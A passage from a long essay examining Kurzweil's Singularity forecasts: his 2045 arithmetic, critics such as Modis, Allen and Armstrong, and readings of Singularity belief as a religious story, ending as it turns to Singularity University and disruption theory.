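The historical data do not establish the feedback either. Kurzweil's curve was already rising in 1910, when calculating machines did next to nothing to design their successors. Engineers and growing budgets must have driven most of the early growth. His chart is good evidence that computing became cheaper at an accelerating rate for a century, but it is much weaker evidence of the cause, which a forecaster needs to know to extend the trend beyond the data.

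### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. But no date on an exponential curve is special, because the curve looks nearly vertical wherever the chart ends. A chart that stops in 1950 shows this phase in the 1940s. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's use of exponentials in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that he meant an event horizon, which is difficult to see past, and not a point of infinity. His reply resolves the problem of infinity but does not explain why the Singularity would occur at a particular date.

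The date comes from a threshold of computing power in the 2005 book. Kurzweil assumed that 10^16 calculations per second were enough to match one human brain, so ten billion brains would manage 10^26. He forecast that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. A world that spent a trillion dollars a year on computing would buy a billion times that amount, adding 10^26 calculations per second each year, about as much as all living human brains together.

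Kurzweil did not call that the Singularity, because it would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He wrote that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the trillion dollars would buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He therefore set the date of the Singularity at 2045.

The argument includes no reason for choosing a billion as the threshold, so the table shows how the date changes with other thresholds. One column uses the pace that Kurzweil's two figures imply, with "early 2030s" taken as 2032. The other assumes that computing per dollar doubles every year from then on.

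| Computing added each year, compared with all human brains | Calculations per second that $1,000 must buy | Date at Kurzweil's implied pace | Date with one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10^17 | 2032 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 10^20 | 2036 | 2042 |
| A million times | 10^23 | 2041 | 2052 |
| A billion times | 10^26 | 2045 | 2062 |
| A trillion times | 10^29 | 2049 | 2072 |

At one doubling a year, Kurzweil's threshold would not be reached until 2062. Reaching it in 2045 would require an average doubling time of about five months. He suggested that special-purpose chips and idle computers on the Internet might raise the early figure a thousandfold, which would lengthen the required average to about eight months. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology was doubling in power every year and would improve by a factor of a billion in 25 years.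 Twenty-five yearly doublings give a factor of only about 34 million, so that forecast also required the doubling time to keep shrinking.

Kurzweil pointed out that even if his estimate of the brain's capacity was wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would move by relatively few years. The forecast therefore depends more on the choice of threshold and growth rate than on the neuroscience.

The calculation covers only hardware, which Kurzweil called necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come largely from reverse engineering the brain, which robots the size of blood cells would scan from inside in the 2020s. As part of this argument about software, he forecast that a simulation of human intelligence would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

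Others had drawn such curves before Kurzweil. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. Like Kurzweil, he had to choose a quantity to represent progress as a whole.

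Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates. He lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to about 10^14 calculations per second because neurons fire far less often than he had assumed. He also relied on large neural networks, which had learned to write and converse, for much of what he had once expected from brain scanning. If computing power doubles every year, a brain estimate a hundred times lower should bring the hardware milestones forward by six or seven years. Neither date moved, so the forecasts seem to depend less on the arithmetic than the 2005 book suggests.

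### Choosing the events and the curve

Kurzweil also plotted landmark events in the history of life and technology, which grew closer together towards the present. One of these charts used a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of his most persistent critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) called *The Singularity Is Near* one of the most serious works on its subject, but accused Kurzweil of practising "para-science", with loose definitions, poorly verified data and no estimates of uncertainty.

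According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis compiled his "canonical milestones" from thirteen sources, including himself. He explained in an appendix to a later chapter that each date is generally the average of a cluster of events, so someone had to decide which events were important and which belonged together.

Such decisions can make a chart show acceleration on their own. Suppose a historian names one landmark from ten years ago, one from a hundred, one from a thousand, and so on back to the first cells. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before it, so the chart shows steady acceleration, but the historian may just know recent events in more detail. Using thirteen sources helps only a little if all their compilers also know the recent past better.

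Modis's main objection, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, was that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He argued that by the time the curve falls visibly below the exponential, only about a tenfold increase remains. The mathematics of the standard S-curve supports this, since the curve is 10% below its initial exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. At a hundredth of the ceiling it is only 1% below, a gap too small to detect in noisy data. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect a ceiling, but early data cannot show how high it is.

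Kurzweil had already accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and expected the next technology to continue the trend. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, replied that slow periods separate successive S-curves. Computing is a poor example for Modis's argument, since it kept getting cheaper through four changes of technology on Kurzweil's chart. Modis has a better case for other trends, such as the growth of the American economy, which he noted was no longer exponential.

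Modis checked the milestones again in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, with twenty more years of data. An exponential trend predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But the choice of milestones is a problem here too. An advocate of acceleration could nominate the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, on which today's language models depend, and Modis's test has no rule for deciding whether it counts.

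The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to extrapolating from a few data points. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer directly from the brain, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts inferred that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. But many different growth curves fit two data points. If the rate rises by 38 bits a minute every four years, it reaches 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If it multiplies by 20 every four years, it reaches 1.4 million bits a minute, or nearly 180,000 letters. A forecaster has to know what limits the signal to choose between these curves.

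Kurzweil's computing curve is based on far more than two data points. He had weaker grounds for extending the same confidence to brain scanning, and for expecting higher-resolution scans to lead to an understanding of how the brain works.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed that last step in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They argued that researchers had barely begun to understand the brain, so research would have to speed up enormously for them to understand it well enough by 2045.

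Allen and Greaves doubted that progress in understanding the brain would speed up, citing what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces a passage in which they wrote that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more neural variation they find, and that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". On this view, scientists with better tools find new questions faster than they answer old ones. In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows in proportion to the power of the tools, whereas Allen and Greaves expected each further piece of understanding to take more work.

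In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he parodied. Allen's article cited only the 2001 essay and, in Kurzweil's view, did not answer the book's arguments.

The book does address the brain's complexity directly. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, mostly repetitive. Kurzweil estimated that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million, which he said was less than the program for Microsoft Word. He argued that the brain's initial design therefore can't be more complicated than that, apart from a modest addition for the cell's machinery, and that most of the brain's complexity comes later, as it learns. He added that whole regions repeat the same wiring, and that a model of a region is often simpler than a model of one of its neurons.

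However, a short design can still be hard to understand. A few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them, and a genome needs a growing body to turn it into a brain. Kurzweil showed that the description of the brain is compact, but he did not show that scientists would soon be able to understand it.

Since then, researchers have advanced AI mainly by training large neural networks on vast amounts of text and other data, a route that neither side emphasised. They did this without a detailed theory of the brain or a copy of one. Allen and Greaves may well have been right that neuroscience would move slowly, but this held up AI much less than they expected. Their own list included building something from scratch, which has gone much further than their article suggested it would. Kurzweil was wrong about the importance of scanning, but right that a fairly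 compact design can acquire complicated abilities by learning.

Both sides were arguing about 2045, so it is too early to say who was right. A complexity brake might still slow AI research if each improvement in the machines becomes harder to find, but testing that claim requires different evidence from testing the one about brains.

### Grading the forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains forecasts for 2009 and 2019, so readers can compare his confidence with his results. In 2010 he graded the 2009 forecasts himself and rated 127 of 147 (86%) as correct, 115 of them entirely and 12 essentially. In another count, he rated 102 of 108 as correct.

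In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, set out to check the forecasts independently. He first graded ten chosen at random and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle, though most rated only some. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, also rated them, much more harshly.

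Armstrong repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. He asked volunteers to rate 105 statements, presented in random order, on the same scale, and 34 volunteers returned ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Graders | Year forecast | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
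|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 14%, including partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The first three rows show grades for forecasts from the same book for the same year. Part of the gap between the grades comes from how the forecasts were counted. Kurzweil counted either 147 or 108 forecasts in text that Armstrong split into 172. If one technology fails to appear, a grader can count a single miss or one for every statement that depended on it. Splitting can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counted as two statements, this gives him one miss and one easy hit.

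Kurzweil's wording leaves more room for interpretation. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that he says "typical" where others would say "common", and "common" for anything a customer can buy. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives the example of his claim that computers would disappear by 2010. The claim was false if taken literally, but taken loosely it meant little more than that digital devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular. A sympathetic grader can choose the loose reading every time, and forecasters are especially sympathetic when grading themselves. The volunteers may have erred the other way by overlooking existing products they had never seen.

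Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, because many of the forecasts were specific. But he had no base rate to compare the figure with, and admitted that this was an impression. Others pointed out that some forecasts were obvious and that many would be right or wrong together, so the percentages are weaker evidence of skill than they seem.

Kurzweil's forecasts were more accurate about software than hardware, though the software often came late. On five of the forecasts for 2019, every volunteer who gave a rating chose "false". These included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. The nanotube computers he predicted did not arrive either. One reader noted in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and machine translation in conversation had come true only in the previous few years. His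 record is therefore a reason to add several years to his dates, but there is less reason to doubt him about AI than about virtual reality.

### Human-level AI by 2029

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also claimed repeatedly that AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by then. These are different predictions, since a machine could pass a conversational test long before it could do every job.

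In 2002 Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, with the winnings to go to charity, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules require two-hour interviews. Machines already do well under easier conditions. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who were not experts looking for weaknesses held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once. They took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character.

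As of October 2026, with more than two years to go, neither version has come true. Leading AI companies say that AI systems write much of their code, and these systems also solve mathematical problems written to challenge researchers. They still need human supervision on many longer projects, and robots cannot do most manual work. The narrow version looks likely to come true by 2029, but the broad version looks doubtful because it also requires physical skill.

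Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much stronger now than most specialists would have expected in 2005, when he often met colleagues who thought that understanding the brain in detail would take a century or longer. Even so, success in 2029 would not confirm his 2045 forecast, because achieving human-level AI would not show when computing will reach a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

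### Merging with the machines

Good had hoped that people would keep control of superhuman machines, but Vinge doubted that they could. Vinge had also listed a close link between people and computers as one route to superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil made this merger the centre of his forecast and gave it a timetable. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to begin adding to people's brains in the 2020s, first for memory and the senses and later for reasoning. He predicted that the nonbiological part of a person's intelligence would predominate by the 2030s and be billions of times more capable than the biological part by the 2040s.

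This timetable also contained a promise of personal immortality, since a mind moved into a machine could be backed up. Kurzweil thought that a complete copy of a brain would need 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times more than an equally capable machine, and expected successful copying at the end of the 2030s. But he cared more about gradual replacement, in which a person would never notice the transfer and there would be no "old Ray" and "new Ray". He had already written a health book with the physician Terry Grossman, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he could reach that date if he lived a very long life.

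Gradual change avoids the awkward case in which a copy wakes up while the original is still alive, but it does not show that the original survives. Kurzweil wrote that the biological part would be of "increasingly little consequence". If it is a billionth of the whole, the claim that the same person is still there depends on a theory of identity. Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil's theory as "patternism", the view that a self is a pattern that can endure while the material carrying it changes. Someone who thinks a person is a particular living body would say that the same process slowly kills the person.

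Merging also explains why Kurzweil, unlike Vinge, claims to see past the event horizon. He argued that if the new minds grow out of human ones, civilisation will remain human and people can say something meaningful about it. The two also differed on speed. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and may have no clear beginning or end. Kurzweil's date, 2045, is fifteen years after the end of Vinge's window, which Vinge (2010) still upheld in *The Technological Singularity*.

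Kurzweil treated the Singularity as inevitable. Fisher and Severini note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, called a similar future likely only if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Kurzweil also built institutions around the idea, including Singularity University, which he co-founded in 2008. Through him, the Singularity became something the public could prepare for by looking after their health and learning about the technologies.

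Kurzweil's forecasts about humans merging with machines have fared worse than his forecast for AI. More than halfway through the 2020s, nobody has robots that can travel through the brain's capillaries to scan or extend the brain. Kurzweil had expected machine intelligence and the means of merging with it to arrive at about the same time. If human-level AI arrives by 2029 without these robots, people will face machines that are separate from them, as in Good's argument.

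## The Singularity read as a religious story, 1997 to 2016

From the late 1990s, historians, computer scientists and scholars of religion argued that believers in the Singularity, who predicted that people would soon merge with machines and stop dying, were retelling Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world. Their evidence mostly concerns where this belief came from and why it appeals to people. Some also concluded that the Singularity is unlikely to happen, a claim that needs a separate argument.

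### Noble and Lanier

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the American historian David Noble argued that from about the ninth century, some Christian thinkers came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He traced this hope through the philosopher Francis Bacon to the builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and artificial intelligence. In his view, AI researchers who wanted to free the mind from the body were pursuing the same perfection. He thought the hope did harm because engineers seeking transcendence neglected people's everyday needs.

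Noble's history helps explain why some people built machines, but it can't be used to predict what the machines will do. A monk might build a watermill to regain Adam's dominion over nature, but the mill would grind flour only if the stream was strong enough.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, criticised his colleagues in *One Half a Manifesto*, which the online magazine Edge published in September 2000. He objected to a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers held that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are no more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. Lanier thought five such beliefs prepared people to accept a "new eschatology", or doctrine of last things, in which computers would soon overtake humanity.

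Lanier objected above all to his colleagues' certainty. Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008) quotes a version of his argument from *Wired*, in which he wrote that recognising a great metaphor differs from treating it as the only metaphor as much as "humble science" differs from "dogmatic religion". Lanier ended the Edge version by likening the doctrine to Marxism, because adherents of both claimed to know where history had to go.

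Lanier also argued that faster chips alone would not produce the promised minds, because software was not getting better as computing power grew. This was a reasonable reading of the software of 2000, but it looks much weaker now that neural networks trained on fast chips write and program far better than anything available then. His charge of dogmatism does not depend on this argument.

In *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, an editor at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, summarized Lanier's position as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded." He admitted the summary was uncharitable, and it omits Lanier's argument about software. Kurzweil, the most famous believer in the Singularity, answered more politely in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He agreed with Lanier that subjective experience matters, and so rejected at least one of the ideas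 that supposedly led to belief in the Singularity.

### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, compared the texts in most detail. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) listed three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He later added a division of the world into two opposed sides. His ancient sources include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

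For the modern side of the comparison, Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) relied mainly on Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. The table lists the main parallels he drew.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
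| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of death |
| Certainty | God has ordained a change that is near | Evolution and exponential progress in computing make the change inevitable |
| New world | God sets up a purified kingdom | Minds live in cyberspace and spread through the cosmos. Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter to become intelligent |
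| New bodies | The saved receive glorious, angelic bodies | People copy their minds into machines. In a virtual world, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine" |
| Resurrection | The dead rise | Future minds simulate dead people so closely that, on this view, they live again |

The order of events in the Singularity story also matches the Christian one. Geraci and Robinson (2019) recall in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that in Christian tradition Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec likewise expected robots to support people in a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, before uploaded minds replaced biological life. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest".

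Resurrection is the most revealing parallel between the ancient texts and the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. An argument about faster computers does not require bringing back the dead, so its inclusion by both men suggests that they were answering an older wish. The other parallels are looser. The ancient texts promise relief from wickedness, whereas Moravec wanted relief from forgetting. God judges people in those texts, but entry to Kurzweil's future does not depend on conduct. The division between mind and body fits Moravec, who wanted to leave the body behind, better than Kurzweil, who expected a gradual merger with machines.

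The similarities alone do not show that Moravec and Kurzweil took their ideas from Christianity. People in many cultures have wanted to escape death, and their stories about doing so might look alike without any borrowing. James Hughes, a transhumanist (someone who wants to overcome human limits through technology), partly accepts Geraci's account. His paper *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* traces transhumanism to religious hopes for a perfected world, but calls those hopes "transcultural".

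Geraci's best evidence for borrowing is a comparison with Japan. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese writers such as Mori saw robots as part of the sacred world and did not expect people to escape into machines. If engineers with similar machines tell different stories, the surrounding religion probably shapes those stories. Geraci calls this research a tentative first step.

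He also did fieldwork. He visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and ran an online survey of robot hobbyists, 30% of whom had read at least one of the books he was studying. The survey result doesn't show how many believed what they read, and people who answer a survey advertised on a robotics website may read more about robots than most hobbyists. For his book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life.

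Many people at Carnegie Mellon told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He acknowledged that Western robotics research does not depend on those claims. His fieldwork shows that the story had an audience among enthusiasts, but it gives little reason to think that the story guided laboratory work.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

In popular evangelical belief, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits the joke that the Singularity is "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used a variant, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, as the title of their 2012 novel. The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) complains that "Singularity" had a clear meaning until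 people began to use it for this rapture.

In MacLeod's novel, superhuman minds live on Jupiter. The joke is about the devotion of the people who longed for them, and it leaves open whether such minds are possible.

People mocked believers in the Singularity before the phrase appeared. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1994 satire that treats this belief as an illness whose victims see no point in working in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, a chapter from Stewart Brand's 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, reports that some enthusiasts themselves spoke of a "techno-rapture" and had agreed on a date of about 2035.

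### The Singularitarians

In 1991, Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, defined a Singularitarian as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Others later redefined the word as "Singularity activist" or "friend of the Singularity", which required more than belief. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky described the Singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that was possible and beneficial, and said its supporters should help bring it about. Kurzweil required only that a Singularitarian understand the Singularity and reflect on what it meant for his or her own life.

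The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, gave the activists an organisation to support. Yudkowsky at first wanted to build a superhuman machine as quickly as possible, because he assumed it would be benevolent. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence leads to good behaviour, and he turned to the problem of making such a machine friendly. He still believed the Singularity would come, but he had dropped the most comforting part of the doctrine.

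Geraci classes transhumanist groups as religious, although most of their members disagree. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human "with respect to the superhuman and the subhuman". By that definition, a campaign for the legal rights of chimpanzees might also count as a religion. The Singularitarians shared a hope and a duty to act on it, but whether that makes them a religion depends on the definition used.

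### Horgan changes his mind

In June 2008 the American science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He objected on scientific grounds that nobody knew how the brain produces a mind. That objection, like Allen's later one about the brain, is now much weaker. Kurzweil answered that he based his forecasts on data about computing, and that his critics expected linear progress.

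Horgan also debated Kurzweil that year at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Jose. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls reminding the audience that medicine had made little progress against cancer and schizophrenia. He also told them that he had once become a godlike cosmic computer during a drug trip and had not enjoyed it.

Horgan then thought the cult harmless and funny, but he says it now scares him. ChatGPT surprised him, and some of the world's richest men have adopted versions of the Singularity while growing close to President Trump. He has changed his mind about the believers' power, but he still calls their forecasts pseudoscientific because, he says, there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008. Slow progress in medicine is a fair reason to doubt promises of immortality soon, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems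 can do AI research, where experiments are faster and need no patients.

### Cegłowski's two kinds of argument

Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer behind the bookmarking site Pinboard, attacked the fear of superintelligence in a 2016 talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He divided his objections into those about the argument and those about the people who believe it.

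Several of his objections concern what intelligence can do. He said Stephen Hawking could not have made an unwilling cat get into a carrier. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus. These examples show that a more intelligent creature does not always get its way at once, but they are weaker evidence about who wins in the end, since Australians later killed tens of thousands of emus under a bounty scheme.

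Cegłowski addressed the feedback loop more directly when he compared self-improvement to brain surgery. A mind made of tangled connections may have no separate part that it can find and upgrade. But Good's machine can design a successor instead of operating on itself. Cegłowski also argued that people achieve little alone because they depend on the knowledge and tools of a whole civilisation. A single brilliant machine might therefore make slow progress, though this argument is weaker if the machine can run as thousands of copies and read what people have written.

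To make his case about believers, he asked the audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who say that a UFO is coming and have a clever answer to every objection. A sensible householder can turn them away without refuting them. Cegłowski thought that belief in superintelligence also shows warning signs. He said it makes its followers feel enormously important, and lets atheists believe in something like God because they expect to build it themselves.

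Judging a claim by the people who believe it is a reasonable shortcut for someone who has no time or skill to examine the argument, because strange groups with grand claims are usually wrong. But once someone can check the evidence directly, the believers' strangeness hardly matters. If every believer were modest and sensible, Cegłowski's arguments about believers would be much weaker, but his arguments about intelligence would still need an answer.

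### Three replies

Defenders of the Singularity reply that resemblance to a religion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* illustrates the point. In it, atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors found a peaceful world state, which follows the apocalyptic pattern of catastrophe and then paradise. Engineers built atomic bombs within about thirty years, but the world state never came.

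Geraci disagrees, arguing in *Engineering Prophecies* that the parallel casts doubt on the machines as well, because "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true". This argument from track record has some force. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. If 200 forecasts of one kind have all failed, a standard rule of thumb gives the next one about a 0.5% chance of coming true.

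The figure is useful only if Singularity forecasts are the same kind of prediction as the failed prophecies. Most of the failed prophets relied on scripture, while Moravec and Kurzweil pointed to working machines, as Geraci notes. If a listener thinks the Singularity is equally likely to belong with the failed prophecies or with bold technical forecasts, and that one in ten of those technical forecasts come true, the estimate rises to about 5%. Almost all of the increase comes from how the listener classifies the forecast, so the listener still has to examine the evidence for it. The record of past predictions is also misleading about extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

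Thelot goes further and concludes that the similarities make warnings about AI "of less concern in the making of policy". Thelot identifies six stages in such stories, from a flawed world and a prophecy to a rescue and a utopia. The essay's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. But astronomers who warned of a real asteroid would fit the early stages just as well, and a government that ignored them for that reason would be making a serious mistake.

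Another reply is that Good's argument promises no salvation. That is true of the argument but less true of his paper, which opens by tying human survival to an ultraintelligent machine. A critic can fairly call that opening a promise of rescue, but the argument is the same without it and still lacks a premise about returns.

Defenders also point out that many people who accept Good's argument expect catastrophe. Vinge warned in the abstract of his 1993 paper that "the human era will be ended", and Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known pessimists. Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, reserves "apocalyptic" for stories in which a new world follows the end of the old one, so his comparison doesn't cover forecasts of plain extinction. Most of the pessimists, however, think that a machine with the right aims could bring enormous benefits, so their forecasts still include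 both a heaven and a hell. The defenders' reply works better against the charge of wishful thinking, because hope of immortality may explain some of Kurzweil's confidence but can't explain the pessimists' expectation of death.

### Belief, commitment and missed dates

The parallel is more useful for understanding believers. People tend to examine welcome conclusions less critically than unwelcome ones, and few are more welcome than the idea that we can escape death. An outsider therefore has reason to discount a believer's confidence. Expecting disaster can also be appealing because it can make a person's work seem more important than anything else in history.

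Religious stories also tell people what to do while they wait. Doctorow, quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, could not decide whether the Singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system. He thought it promised that people who are pure and live right will survive to see the great day. Kurzweil's readers could diet and take vitamins in the hope of living to 2045, and the Singularitarians could donate or do research. People who have given years to a cause have more to lose by abandoning it, so they may be more willing to excuse a predicted date that passes without the event.

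The evangelical writer Hal Lindsey suggested in 1970 that the last days could come within forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. He went on publishing prophecies after 1988. The Panacea Society, an English religious group founded in 1919, waited for Jesus to return to Bedford, which its members believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. Geraci and Robinson record that the last member died in 2012, still waiting. Groups can evidently survive for decades even when the event they expect doesn't happen.

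Singularity forecasters have also moved their dates, but competent engineers do the same when a project runs late. A better test is whether forecasters say in advance what evidence would count against them, and change their reasoning when that evidence appears. Vinge met the first condition by describing what a world without a Singularity would look like. Kurzweil did worse when he cut his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold without changing either of his dates.

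### A religious story and a sales pitch

Critics often treat calling the Singularity a religion and calling it marketing as the same criticism. Horgan now calls the Singularity cult "a mutant manifestation of tech-fueled capitalism". The astrophysicist Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict doom serve the same interests as people who predict salvation.

People find a purpose for their lives in a religious story, and those who tell it may give up money or reputation for it. A sales pitch is meant to bring in money, usually soon, and the seller profits whether or not he believes it. Critics can therefore look for signs of religion in what believers give up and how they treat doubt, and for signs of a sales pitch in who gets paid and whether the seller drops the story when it stops bringing in money. Yudkowsky's institute fits the religious description better,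 because it sold no product and its founder later warned against the machine he had set out to build.

The Singularity story can offer a religious kind of hope and also help raise money. In 2003 Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a bill to fund nanotechnology, and said that humans do not stay within "the limitations of biology". Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on the field, though he does not separate their influence from that of the universities and companies that also wanted the money. Kurzweil and his co-author Terry Grossman also sold vitamins and supplements to people who hoped to live long enough to live forever.

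## Singularity University and the language of disruption, 2008 to 2020

In September 2008, Kurzweil, the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and several others founded Singularity University, which sold courses on fast-improving technologies to graduates, officials and company executives. It taught executives that newcomers with new technology could soon overtake their firms. Silicon Valley already called this disruption, a term from a theory about disk drives. The school is the most literal example for critics who think talk of the Singularity is technology marketing in grander words, because it put the Singularity's name on management training.

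### How a worse product wins

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, set out the theory in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He argued that successful, well-managed companies lose their markets because their managers do what good managers should, listening to their best customers and investing where profits are highest.

*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of disruption to Christensen's study of companies that made disk drives. Established makers usually led in what he called sustaining innovations, which improved something customers already valued, such as capacity. Newcomers led in selling drives that were smaller, lighter and more rugged but worse by the usual measures, and the established makers fell behind. Christensen called these innovations disruptive.

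A hypothetical example shows how a worse drive can win. Buyers need 100 megabytes, and their needs grow by 20% a year. The leading drive holds 100 megabytes and a newcomer's small drive holds 25, and both improve by 50% a year. The small drive always holds a quarter as much as the leading one, but after a little over six years it holds about 310 megabytes, which is all those buyers need. By then the leading drive holds more than 1,200 megabytes, but few buyers will pay extra for space they can't use.

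The established makers could have built the small drive themselves. Christensen argues that they didn't because they expected low margins and a small market, and their existing customers didn't want it. Lower-level managers kept choosing safer projects, even when their superiors asked for disruptive ones. Once its product improved, the newcomer moved into more profitable markets, and the established firms, also pursuing profit, retreated to their most profitable remaining customers.

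The theory depends on products improving faster than customers' needs, which Christensen called overshoot. If needs in the example also grew by 50% a year, the small drive would never be good enough. The theory is also narrower than the popular use of "disruption". The World Economic Forum's *What is disruptive innovation?* (2016) reports that Christensen did not consider Uber disruptive, though many people treated the ride-hailing company as the model disrupter. Uber had started with people who already took taxis, and it did not begin with a worse service that slowly improved.

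### Lepore, 77 cases and a reply

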